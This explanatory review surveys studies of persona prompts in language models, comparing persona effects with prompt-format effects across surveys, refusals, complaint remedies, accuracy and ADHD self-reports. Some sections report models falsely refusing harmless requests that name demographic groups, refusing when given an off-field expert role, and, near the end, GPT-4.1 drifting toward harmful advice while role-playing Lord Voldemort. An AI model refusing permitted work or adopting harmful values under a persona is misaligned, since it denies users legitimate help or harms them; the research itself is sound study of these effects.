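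Matching the human difference is the right target only if the model's answers without a persona are already right on average, and often they aren't. Without a profile, the models' average politeness rating was 0.38, while the human average was 0.58. Nearly any profile that raised the ratings brought them closer to those of the people it named, but only 5 of the 11 profiles moved them in the direction the group actually differed. Adding a persona can therefore improve agreement by correcting an error unrelated to the persona, as probably happened in Hu and Collier's toxicity experiment.

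### How the wording of a profile changes the result

Early work on demographic prompts showed how much the model and wording mattered. In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models from six families on seven datasets covering toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and stance (whether a text is for or against something). The prompt asked how a person of a given gender, race, age, education and political affiliation would rate the text. They took the most common answer across several profiles and compared it with the answer to a prompt without a profile.

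In the most extreme cases, the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Dolly-V2 changed more than 80% of its answers. Most models in that family did no better than random guessing at predicting individual annotators' ratings. Among more capable models, accuracy improved by up to 8 percentage points, although it fell on some datasets, particularly those about stance. Accuracy did not improve more in models whose answers changed more.

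The improvements probably did not come from knowledge of the annotators. Five of the seven datasets contained no demographic information, so Beck and colleagues used other annotators' profiles from the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues. Accuracy still rose on some of these five. On one set of news comments, for example, OPT-IML went from 58% to 64%. The improvements may instead come from taking a majority vote over several prompts, since voting over formats also makes answers more reliable.

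Beck and colleagues then kept the profiles fixed and changed the rest of the prompt. With InstructGPT, paraphrasing the instruction changed between 2% and 14% of the answers, depending on the dataset, and removing it changed between 8% and 40%. By contrast, switching the profile from male to female barely affected how often the models chose each label on the toxicity data. That small effect may well be correct, since in Hu and Collier's sample from the same dataset, removing gender from the regression reduced the explained variation by less than half a percentage point.

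*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* examines the wording of the profile, using five open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It varies how the model is given the role: directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman") or through an interview in which the persona has answered questions about identity. It also varies how the prompt conveys the group: with a plain label, a label with its category ("a person of gender female") or a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"). Combining these gives nine kinds of prompt, which the study applied to 15 combinations of gender and ethnicity.

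The largest differences appeared when the models wrote descriptions of themselves in character. All prompts were in English, but models playing Hispanic personas sometimes answered in another language. The table shows how often they did so with prompts that used plain labels and with a direct prompt that used a name.

| Model | Direct, label | Third person, label | Interview, label | Direct, name |
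|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 72.2% | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.5% | 69.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 31.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3% | 2.8% | 12.6% | 0.0% |

OLMo 2 32B's Hispanic personas nearly always switched language with the third-person prompt but never with the interview, so a researcher who used only one format would reach the opposite conclusion from one who used the other. Llama 3.1 8B is an exception, since the interview made switching more common.

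Stereotyped vocabulary followed a similar pattern. The study counted words that a model used significantly more often for a group than for White or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for several non-White groups. In Llama 3.3 70B's self-descriptions, the standard deviation of these counts across groups was about 14 words with a direct prompt and a plain label. Using a name instead of the label lowered it by about 6 words, and using the interview by about 5. Switching from the direct form to the third person made no significant difference to this spread in any of the five models.

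Survey answers were much less sensitive to the wording. The study measured the distance between simulated and real answer distributions, which was 0.25 for random answers. For OLMo 2 7B, the most accurate model, the average distance was 0.14 with the direct and third-person prompts and 0.12 with interview prompts that used labels. Prompts that used names did no better than 0.14, even in the interview format. The model's distance varied more between groups than between prompts, from 0.12 for Black personas to about 0.16 for White men.

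Names may reduce stereotyping partly because they are a weaker signal. Some surnames common among Black Americans led the models to describe people from France, so the prompts failed to convey the intended group. Weeber and colleagues tried to limit this problem with first names by using a name for a combination of gender and ethnicity only if at least 90% of North Carolina registered voters with that name belonged to that combination. But a model may not associate the names with the same groups.

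The problem also affects user personas. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) uses questions about health, salaries and law, and signals the user's identity through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label. According to its title, these cues lead to inconsistent conclusions about bias. A dialect or an earlier conversation also changes the text in ways unrelated to identity, so part of the measured persona effect may be an effect of wording.

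## Experiments that vary demographic or biographical personas together with format

Schwager and colleagues combined five short biographies of invented Americans with five wordings of each biography and five versions each of the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the option symbols. This makes 5⁵ = 3,125 prompts for every item.

The experiment covered 13 open models from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 items on broad personality traits such as extraversion, and the Short Dark Triad, which covers narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate people. Both questionnaires offer five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

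### How far equivalent prompts move the answers

The model assigns a probability to each of the five options under each prompt, so comparing two prompts requires a distance between two sets of probabilities. Schwager and colleagues used the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other, where movement is the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves.

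Suppose a model with numbered options puts 40% on "neutral" and 60% on "agree". With lettered options, the 40% stays on "neutral" but the 60% moves one step, to "strongly agree". The distance is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 steps. If the 60% had moved three steps, to "strongly disagree", the distance would be 1.8. A measure of only how much probability changed options would be the same in both cases.

Schwager and colleagues held the persona fixed and averaged this distance over all pairs of its 625 prompts. The table shows the results, in steps of the five-point scale, for the smallest and largest model of each family.

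| Model | Big Five | Short Dark Triad |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.64 | 0.88 |

Two prompts with the same meaning gave answers between half a step and one step apart. The average gap would be 1.6 steps if every prompt made the model certain of a randomly picked option. Larger Llama and Qwen models were more consistent than small ones, but in the Ministral and Gemma families the smallest model was the most consistent.

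In almost all the models, changing the task instruction or the option symbols moved answers further than rewording the biography or the item did. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction and Llama models to the symbols. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* similarly found weak effects from rewording personas in an additional check, which tried two alternative phrasings of every persona template. Phrasing significantly affected stereotyped vocabulary in one of the five models and the accuracy of survey answers in two.

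### Dividing the variation between persona and format

These distances show how much format matters, but not whether it matters more than the persona. For that, Schwager and colleagues calculated variance shares directly from the distances. The total variation among N prompts is the sum of the squared distances over all pairs, divided by N. The variation within a component is the same calculation restricted to pairs that have the same level of that component, such as the same persona, and added up over the levels. Then

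share of a component = (total variation − variation within the component) / total variation.

In the earlier example, persona A scores 4 with numbered options and 6 with lettered ones, while persona B scores 5 and 7. The six pairs of scores have squared distances of 1, 4, 9, 1, 4 and 1, which add up to 20, and dividing by the four prompts gives a total of 5. Persona A's two scores have a squared distance of 4, which divided by two prompts gives 2. Persona B's scores also give 2, so the two personas together give 4. The persona's share is therefore (5 − 4)/5 = 20%, the same as in the ordinary calculation. The version with distances also works on whole sets of probabilities, so a persona that makes the model less certain without changing its average answer still counts as having an effect.

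The artifact share is the fraction of what format and persona together explain that is due to format. It was above 50% for most items in most models. The persona's share was close to zero in the smallest models and grew with model size, but even at 14 billion parameters the artifact share was still above 50% for some Big Five items. On the Short Dark Triad, the median item had an artifact share between 80% and 100% in most models.

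An artifact share of 50% means that four format components combined have the same share as one persona. If the persona has a share of 20% and each format component has 5%, the artifact share is 50%, although the persona's share is four times that of each format component and its effect is roughly twice as large in scale steps. The average format component matches the persona only when the artifact share reaches 80%. The Dark Triad results exceed 80% in most models. The finding that most items exceed 50% doesn't establish that the average format component matches the persona, and adding a fifth format component could only raise the artifact share.

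Someone who wants to know why two published studies disagree should compare the persona effect with the sum of the format components, because published studies usually differ in instruction, symbols and wording all at once. A researcher who plans to change only the option symbols should compare the persona effect with the symbol component alone.

The biographies are another reason for caution. Antonia Crockett's hobbies are weak evidence of whether she is talkative and even weaker evidence of whether she manipulates people. A careful human reader might well give similar answers for all five characters on many of the items. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their personas may be too thin for these questionnaires. Since the characters are invented, nobody knows how much their answers should differ, so a low persona share may reflect uninformative biographies as much as an unreliable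 model.

Format effects could also be larger or smaller under other methods. Schwager and colleagues scored option probabilities rather than written replies, and most models put 10–15% of the probability on something other than an answer option. Qwen3 8B put almost none there and its answers still moved by 0.63 steps on the Big Five, so this isn't the main cause of the instability. The experiment also never reversed the order of the options. The artifact share leaves out interactions, which account for a large part of the variation and may include persona effects that appear only in certain formats. It's unclear whether much larger commercial models would show the same pattern.

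### When a small effect means that the model ignored the prompt

Some of the format changes barely affected Llama 3.2 1B's answers, but the persona also had almost no effect. The answers depended mainly on the option symbols. Schwager and colleagues conclude that the model failed to process the parts of the prompt it seemed robust to.

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports a similar result for a larger model, the open Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters. Replacing the entire demographic identity in prompts that asked for a group's opinions shifted the model's predictions by only 3.9% of their total error. In the paper's main experiment, the prediction for one group was typically no closer to that group's real answers than to another group's. Such a result would look good in a test for bias, but it means the model can't simulate the groups.

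### Refusals when a prompt names a group

In one experiment on false refusals, where a model declines a harmless request, personas had a larger effect than rewording the prompt. The experiment, reported in *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), tested 15 demographic personas based on gender, race, religion and disability. The prompts asked, for example, whether a Muslim person would classify a text as offensive. This asks the model to predict someone's judgment rather than adopt a role.

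Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues gave 16 open models three tasks: rating how offensive a text is, rating how polite it is, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their nine prompt templates combined three phrasings with three levels of restriction. The loosest level let the model answer freely, the next added "Only answer with the label", and the strictest also told the model to pick one of the options. Testing every combination would have been too expensive, so they turned each text into ten prompts with varying personas and templates, for about 127,000 prompts per model.

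The refusal rate depended most on the model, followed by the task, the persona and the template. On the offensiveness task, refusal rates ranged from 0% for Qwen2.5 32B to 87% for Llama 2 13B. Averaged over models and tasks, the rate was 14.7% when the prompt named a Black person and 12.3% for a White person, compared with 4.3% for a man and 4.2% for an able-bodied person.

The model ranks first largely because of the two Llama 2 models, which date from 2023 and refused most of the offensiveness prompts. Without them, the model's share would be smaller and the other factors' shares larger. The template also had more influence than its last place suggests. In a regression that estimates all the factors together, naming a Black person rather than an atheist multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 14. The odds were about 7 times as high with the template that drew the most refusals as with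 the one that drew the fewest. Most of that difference came from the instruction to answer only with the label, which cut the odds by a factor of about 4.5 in two of the three phrasings. Also telling the model to pick an option made almost no further difference.

Ranking the factors separately also hides how personas and templates interact. The table shows refusal rates on the offensiveness task for two models.

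| Prompts | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen1.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| No persona, all templates | 0.03% | 0% |
| Persona, all templates | 13.2% | 17.3% |
| Persona, free answer only | 39.7% | 52.0% |

Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7% of the prompts that allowed a free answer. These made up about a third of all prompts, so they account for nearly all of its overall refusal rate of 13.2%. It must therefore have refused almost none of the prompts that asked for only a label, and the same holds for Qwen1.5 32B. These models refused when the prompt both named a group and left room for an explanation. Neither condition alone was enough, so it makes little sense to ask which mattered more.

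Refusals became rare in later Llama and Qwen models, and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated persona effects. However, Gemma 2 refused more often than the first Gemma models. Where refusals disappeared, the persona effect on them had to disappear too, because a model that never refuses can't refuse one group more than another. The persona may still have changed which label the model chose, but this analysis doesn't cover that.

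### Separating a person's identity from the words that convey it

Researchers often test a model for bias by changing one detail about a person and counting how many of the model's answers change. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that this count means little without a comparison. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer to 14.1%, a difference that chance can easily explain.

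Longer edits are likely to change more answers, so Yang and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase each prompt while altering about the same fraction of the text as the demographic edit did. They applied this comparison to a set of clinical cases that earlier researchers had used to show that models react to a patient's gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, when chance alone would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold.

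However, identity can still affect answers even if changing it alters them no more often than paraphrasing does. Suppose that swapping the gender changes 15 answers in 100, all towards less treatment, while paraphrasing changes 15 with no consistent direction. Only the first pattern is bias. Yang and colleagues found this kind of effect when a model guessed people's occupations from short biographies. Their test took direction into account and detected clear gender bias, even though the effect was small.

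The same problem arises when the persona describes the user instead of a patient or the subject of a biography. Weeber and colleagues tested two versions of each of their three cues (a label, a name and an earlier conversation) on seven models. The models' answers correlated strongly across the six versions, and explicit labels produced the largest differences between groups. But the choice of cue could change which groups got different answers. Gemma 3 27B answered "yes" to one health question when the prompt had no information about the user. When the prompt included "The user is" and a gender, it said yes only to the non-binary user. When the prompt included "I am" and a gender, it said no to everyone. It said yes only to users with men's names when the cue was a name, and yes to everyone when the cue was a conversation history.

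### The writing style of people who complain

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, examined user personas consisting only of a writing style. Priest took 1,000 complaints from a public database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrite every complaint in 36 styles. The styles combined two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education, and three levels of income and status. Both models had to keep every fact.

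Three systems decided whether the bank should do nothing, fix something without paying, or pay the customer. Two were the same GPT models. The third, Jev, returns a probability for each remedy instead of a single answer. Priest scored every text with Jev under all six orders of the options and divided the variation in the probability of a payment by source. The total excludes differences between complaints.

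| Source of variation among versions of the same complaint | Share |
|---|---|
| Persona effects that appear in both models' rewrites | 1.6% |
| Other persona effects that depend on the rewriting model or option order | 0.06% |
| Which model wrote the rewrite | 47% |
| Combination of complaint, persona and rewriting model | 39% |
| Option order and noise | 12% |

Only 0.04 percentage points of the 1.6% come from a persona effect that is the same for every complaint. The rest comes from effects that vary by complaint, such as when sounding older helps with a mortgage dispute but not with a credit card dispute.

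The 47% means that one model's rewrites of a complaint got systematically different results from the other's, regardless of the persona. Some of this difference may come from changed facts rather than style. Two other language models checked a sample of GPT-4o-mini's rewrites, and one flagged an important factual change in 3.3% of them and the other in 11.7%. The two checkers agreed poorly on which rewrites were faulty. When Priest excluded every rewrite that either checker had flagged, decisions on the same complaint still disagreed nearly as often.

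The 39% could reflect accidental wording, persona effects that appear in only one model's rewrites, or both, because each model wrote only one version of a complaint in each style. Priest thinks most of it is accidental wording, which is plausible, but he can't establish that from his data. A second rewrite by the same model in the same style would separate the two. Without one, 1.6% is an estimate of only the persona effects that appear in both models' rewrites, and the total could be considerably higher.

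Priest also measured how much probability would have to move between remedies to make Jev's answers to two texts match. The average was 0.021 when Jev scored the same text twice, 0.058 with the options reversed, and 0.091 for two rewrites of a complaint by different models in the same style. It was 0.092 when the two models wrote in different styles. Changing the persona therefore added almost nothing to the difference that rewriting had already produced.

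To check that the systems' decisions depended on the facts in the complaints, Priest changed those facts in 200 of them. One edit added a documented bank error that had cost the customer money, and another made the problem the customer's own mistake. The gap between these two versions was 49 times the largest persona gap for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's ratio is so high mainly because its persona gaps were small, since the added bank error moved its decisions less than it moved GPT-4o-mini's. The small persona effects therefore can't be due to a model failing to use its input, as with Llama 3.2 1B.

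These results all concern user personas. Jev and the GPT models had to judge complaints fairly, not play an older or less educated person, and the prompt never stated who was writing. The style was also often a weak signal. When asked to guess the writer's background, GPT-4o-mini attributed 96% of the texts to young writers and 92% to college-educated ones, although half were meant to sound old and half to sound like people who had only finished high school. Its education gap was much larger where Jev recognised the intended style than where the style was ambiguous. The 1.6% therefore isn't comparable to a figure for assigned personas, where the prompt states the character and the answer is supposed to change.

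Complaints written in older, college-educated and higher-status styles still got slightly better remedies, but payment rates differed by no more than half a percentage point between groups. Two versions of the same complaint got different payment decisions in 2.6% to 6.3% of cases, depending on the system. This figure can be much larger than the difference between groups because gains and losses cancel out in a group average.

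An attempted remedy also suggests that the two problems are separate. Priest had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every complaint in one plain, polite style before deciding it. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its status gap by 87%, but decisions still varied about as much across versions of the same complaint. The same treatment reversed Jev's age and education gaps. Priest ran the variance analysis only for Jev, and only after seeing the main results.

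### Whether the best persona stays the best

*Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) measures accuracy, which a demographic persona shouldn't affect. Five Llama and Qwen models answered about 5,000 multiple-choice questions under 41 conditions, including groups such as "an old person", occupations such as "a biologist", and two baselines. Guerra-Solano and Li repeated this in 48 settings, which combined four ways of assigning the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures.

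They measured how much a persona's accuracy differs between two settings picked at random. They also took the questions that a persona got right in at least one of the 48 settings and calculated how many it failed to answer correctly in at least one other.

| Model | Average accuracy | Difference between two settings | Questions not right in every setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.1% | 3.7 points | 99.96% |
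| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 3.0 points | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 points | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.8% | 1.0 points | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.7% | 1.6 points | 52.8% |

The figures in the last column are high partly because a single failure in 48 attempts is enough to count. When only 12 of the settings are used, the figure for Qwen2.5 14B falls from 52.8% to 32.1%. Some of the failures are also resampling noise, since two of the three temperatures were above 0.

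The question format mattered more than the temperature or the way the persona was assigned. However, two of the four question formats asked the model to explain its reasoning, which is more than a change of format. Explaining its reasoning helped Qwen2.5 14B, which is probably why that model's accuracy varied more between settings than the 7B model's did. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, some of the variation comes from a scoring problem. The scoring program couldn't read 13% of its replies when the persona prompt was just a label such as "a biologist", and 26% when a longer prompt told it to mirror the persona's knowledge. Its share of wrong answers rose by only 6 points, so the unreadable replies could account for the whole increase.

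Guerra-Solano and Li then compared a stable setting (temperature 0, a bare persona and a plain answer) with an unstable one (temperature 1, an elaborate persona and an explained answer). The most and least accurate personas differed between the two settings. This is a good reason not to name the best persona for a task after testing one prompt, but it is weaker evidence that format changes what a persona does. If "an adult" and "a young person" are equally accurate, noise alone determines which ranks higher, so their order can change between settings even if format has no effect.

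### What the designs share and where they differ

The four experiments that crossed personas with prompt formats or rewrites differ in most of their ingredients.

| Personas | Other changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 short biographies, assigned | Persona wording, instruction, item wording, option symbols | Questionnaire answers |
| 15 groups named in the question | Phrasing, restriction on the answer, task, model | Refusals |
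| 36 writing styles of users | Rewriting model, option order | Remedies for complaints |
| 41 groups, occupations and baselines, assigned | Persona format, question format, temperature | Accuracy |

In three of the four experiments, the persona should have little or no effect on the answer. A harmless request doesn't become harmful because it mentions a Black person, a bank owes the same refund to a customer who writes badly, and a man and a woman should get the same answer to a maths question. A small persona effect is therefore desirable in these experiments, but it is weak evidence of how strongly a model reacts when a persona is relevant. In the fourth experiment, the biographies should have changed the answers, but they contained little information about the traits in the questionnaires.

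The experiments also differ in how much they changed the format. Priest's rewrites altered the whole text of a complaint, while the templates of Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues differed by a sentence or two. That alone could make the persona look weak in Priest's experiment and strong in the other. The measured outcome also matters, because naming a group can directly trigger a refusal, whereas a writing style has to affect a decision that depends mostly on the facts.

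None of the four experiments used a persona that describes the behaviour being measured. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues did, with their ADHD personas. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variation in the models' self-reports, and the prompt design for only 0.5%.

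## Traits and characters whose effects exceed those of rewording

Before the ADHD experiment, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) had already found, in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, that personas changed answers more than rewording did. They gave seven models 162 personas, each in the form "You are a ..." followed by a label. The labels covered 12 categories, including race, religion, occupations, and political figures such as Fidel Castro. They also used 30 control personas: "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it by GPT-4, including "capable aide-de-camp" and "dependable underling". Every test was also run without a persona.

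### 162 personas against 30 helpful assistants

The models answered factual questions, questions that invite social stereotypes, and questionnaires on attitudes such as altruism and racism. They also rated how offensive and how racist tweets were. On all these tasks, scores varied more across the 162 personas than across the control personas, whose scores mostly stayed close to those without a persona.

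The largest gap appeared on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about popular misconceptions. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 38.56 percentage points higher when it was told to answer as an "asexual person" than as a "person with fascism ideology". Averaged over three benchmarks, the gap between its best and worst personas was 20.77 points. For GPT-4 it was 4.58 points, the smallest of the seven models. Some of these errors may reflect accurate role-play, since a fascist character could plausibly believe more falsehoods than other people.

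Luz de Araujo and Roth found a larger variance for ordinary personas than for the controls on every attitude in every model. Variance does not grow with the size of the set, whereas the gap between best and worst tends to, and would be about 30% wider among the 162 personas than among the 30 controls even if both had the same bell-shaped spread.

The more serious limitation is that the controls change only the name of the role, while the question, the options and their order stay the same. For the attitude questionnaires, the experiment also averages over 31 wordings of the instruction before making the comparison, which removes most of the variation due to that wording. The results of Schwager and colleagues also suggest that rewording the persona is one of the weaker kinds of format variation.

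The test is also stricter because the controls are only near-synonyms. An "underling" and a "second-in-command" have different ranks, so some of the variation among the controls may reflect differences in meaning. The controls significantly changed the questionnaire answers in 35 of 49 combinations of model and attitude, compared with 44 for the ordinary personas.

Refusals are a partial exception to the overall result, because GPT-4's refusal rates varied more than they did among the controls in only four of the 12 persona categories. Wording also mattered among the ordinary personas, where Gemma 7B refused 28.73% of requests as a "black person" but 3.00% as an "african american person". The labels are not exact synonyms, but a study that used only one of them would have reached a very different conclusion about race.

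A persona's effect also depended on whether the question concerned its own group. On the stereotype questions, the "pansexual person" persona ranked fourth of 193 conditions in overall accuracy but 188th on questions about pansexual people. When the text didn't give enough information to answer, answers tended to name a member of the persona's own group instead of the correct "unknown".

### Experts, laypeople and toddlers

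There is only weak evidence that an expert persona helps most in its own field, as it should if relevance increases persona effects. In the experiment by Luz de Araujo and Roth, the psychologist persona ranked first on psychology questions, but using no persona gave the best average result across all academic subjects.

In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested six newer models from OpenAI and Google on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro. They asked each question 25 times with each prompt. Some prompts told the model it was a "world-class expert" in a field, and others that it was a layperson, a young child, or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

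No expert persona significantly improved any model on GPQA, even in its own field. On MMLU-Pro, only Gemini 2.0 Flash improved, by 8.9 points with the engineering expert. Ignorant personas did more damage, and all three lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA. But the young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the same questions by 9.8 points. Playing a confused child doesn't explain better answers on graduate physics, so this gain looks more like sensitivity to an arbitrary change in the prompt. The experiment had no control personas, so it can't separate that sensitivity from an effect of the persona itself.

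The baseline system prompt already called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so an expert persona may add little. A persona with the wrong expertise can still make the model refuse to answer. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played an expert from another field, it refused on average 10.56 of the 25 attempts at each question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

### Four levels of ADHD

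Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues asked models about the persona rather than about facts. They tested seven models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with no persona or with one that had low, moderate or high ADHD symptoms. Each model described a typical workday in the first person and then completed a 12-item ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36.

Each persona had three versions. The text version described symptoms with adverbs such as "frequently" or "sometimes", and the paraphrase reworded and reordered that description. The scale version rated inattention, hyperactivity and impulsivity from 1 to 7, with a short explanation of each rating. Fifty runs of each combination, minus a few failures, produced 3,473 conversations.

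Three language models then rated the workday narratives on the observer version of the questionnaire, without seeing the persona prompts. The table shows the average scores.

| Persona | Self-report | Observer rating |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| None | 14.7 | 2.2 |
| Moderate | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| High | 29.0 | 20.0 |

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues divided the variation in these scores among four sources.

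| Source of variation | Self-reports | Observer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Model | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Prompt design | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Remainder | 6.8% | 7.2% |

They base their claim that personas are stable mainly on the small remainder, which includes differences between repeated runs. The persona share mostly confirms that the models followed their instructions.

### What the 92.3% depends on

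The personas cover most of the scale by design, from almost no symptoms to severe ones, which raises their share of the variation in self-reports. A rough estimate from the published averages and standard deviations puts that share at about 94%, counting only the nine combinations of three personas and three prompt versions. Without the low persona, it falls to about 71%, although the models and their answers under the other personas are the same.

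The statistical model also has no term for interaction between persona and prompt version, so any interaction goes into the remainder. The average self-reports show some interaction.

| Persona | Scale version | Text version | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Moderate | 15.1 | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| High | 30.1 | 28.2 | 28.6 |

Compared with the text version, the scale version lowers the moderate persona's score by 6 points but raises the high persona's by about 2. These changes partly cancel when each version's scores are averaged, as they did in the earlier two-by-two example where the order of the personas reversed. In the same rough calculation, the interaction accounts for about 1.4% of the variation, roughly four times as much as the main effect of the prompt version. Together they account for less than 2%, so including the missing interaction term would not change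 the overall ranking.

The choice of version matters a lot for the moderate persona, however. Its average self-report is only 0.4 points above the average without a persona in the scale version, but 6.4 points above in the text version. A researcher who used only the scale version might conclude that moderate symptoms barely affect a model's self-report.

Part of this 6-point difference probably comes from content rather than format. The scale version calls the moderate symptoms "mild", rates them 3 out of 7, and describes them as causing only minor disruption. The text version mentions forgotten appointments and missed deadlines, and a person who misses deadlines should score higher.

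The 0.5% share for prompt design also covers only changes to the persona description. The questionnaire's items and answer options stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test the changes in option symbols and item wording that Schwager and colleagues made. Including those changes would probably have increased the format share.

### When the questionnaire repeats the persona

The persona prompt and the questionnaire describe the same symptoms. If the prompt describes a persona who frequently loses focus, the model can answer a questionnaire item about attention by converting "frequently" into a number. This requires reading comprehension but no understanding of how a person with ADHD would think or act.

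The scale version can be used to test this explanation because it sets all three groups of symptoms to 6, 3 or 1 on a scale from 1 to 7. Converted linearly to a scale from 0 to 36, these ratings become 30, 12 and 0. The models' average self-reports were 30.1, 15.1 and 0.9, and 29.9, 12.5 and 0.5 in a second experiment where they completed the questionnaire after six turns of conversation. The fit is close enough to make this conversion the simplest explanation, though matching averages don't prove that the models converted each item this way.

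The observer ratings are the best evidence against this objection. The language models that gave these ratings saw only the narratives, yet their scores separated the personas almost as clearly as the self-reports did. They even separated the moderate persona in the scale version (13.4) from no persona (2.2), where the self-reports were nearly equal. Five psychologists who also didn't know the personas rated 20 of the narratives. Their average ratings agreed closely with those of the language models (0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement), although the sample was small and the 95% interval is wide, from 0.57 to 0.99.

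So the persona also changes what a model writes about itself outside the questionnaire. But a narrative can restate the persona too. The task invited the models to include moments of "distraction" and "frustration", and a model that has just read about missed deadlines can easily put one in its story without actually missing a deadline.

Self-reports and narrative ratings may have little in common when the prompt contains no persona description to restate. Without a persona, the models reported moderate symptoms, with an average of 14.7, but raters found almost none in the models' narratives. A self-report of about 15 can therefore come with a narrative rating of 2 or 13, depending on the prompt.

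### The decline over 18 turns

In the second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had the models talk for 18 turns with a neutral partner that asked simple questions. The models completed the questionnaire after 6, 12 and 18 turns, and the raters scored the conversation up to each point. Across 1,370 conversations, the models' self-reports barely changed, but the high and moderate personas showed weaker symptoms as the conversations went on.

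| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observer, turn 6 | Observer, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| None | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

For the high persona, GPT 5.1's observer rating fell by 5.5 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 1.3. Persona still accounted for 80.3% of the variation in observer ratings and prompt design for 1.8%, so these declines are far too small to erase the difference between personas.

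The steady self-reports fit the conversion explanation, because the models could refer to the persona description every time they filled in the questionnaire. The falling observer ratings are harder to interpret, because the models may have gradually returned to their usual character or the conversation may have moved to topics where symptoms rarely come up. The raters also agreed less with one another as the conversations grew longer.

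### From self-description to behaviour

A stronger test would ask the model to do something that the persona prompt doesn't describe. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compares models with and without trait personas. A persona with strong self-regulation significantly raised the models' self-reported self-regulation. But most attempts to tell from a model's behaviour in separate tasks whether it had a persona gave non-significant results.

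Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, looked for a link between self-reports and behaviour in 11 models. They used a card game to measure risk-taking, and tests of giving in to social pressure, honest confidence and implicit bias. Before each task, the models answered a questionnaire about the specific behaviour, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully.

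For social pressure, the correlation between stated intention and behaviour was 0.47 when both were in the same conversation. It fell to −0.07 when the task was in a new conversation, where the model could not see its earlier answers. Using 30 personas instead of the usual changes in temperature, random seed and system prompt raised this second correlation only to 0.09. For honesty, personas lowered the correlation between separate conversations from 0.53 to 0.38. Personas made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but they did not create a link between self-report and behaviour in any model that lacked one.

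A persona could affect both the questionnaire and the task in ways that don't match, so these correlations don't rule out an effect on behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues also chose their characters for variety, so many of the descriptions probably had little to do with card games or honesty. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a large persona share in self-reports means an equally large share in behaviour.

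### System prompts, examples and the words "in character"

Some characters change how models respond to requests. In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues made GPT-4.1 play the Harry Potter villain Lord Voldemort and scored its adoption and value drift, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Adoption is how firmly the model presents itself as the character, even when asked to step out of it. Value drift mostly measures how far its answers move towards harmful advice and other misaligned behaviour.

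They put the Voldemort persona either in the system prompt, which contains a developer's instructions to the model, or in the conversation, as 32 examples with biographical facts about him. They also fine-tuned the model on the character.

| How GPT-4.1 received the persona | Adoption | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the conversation | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt, with an instruction to stay in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |
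| System prompt, only "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |

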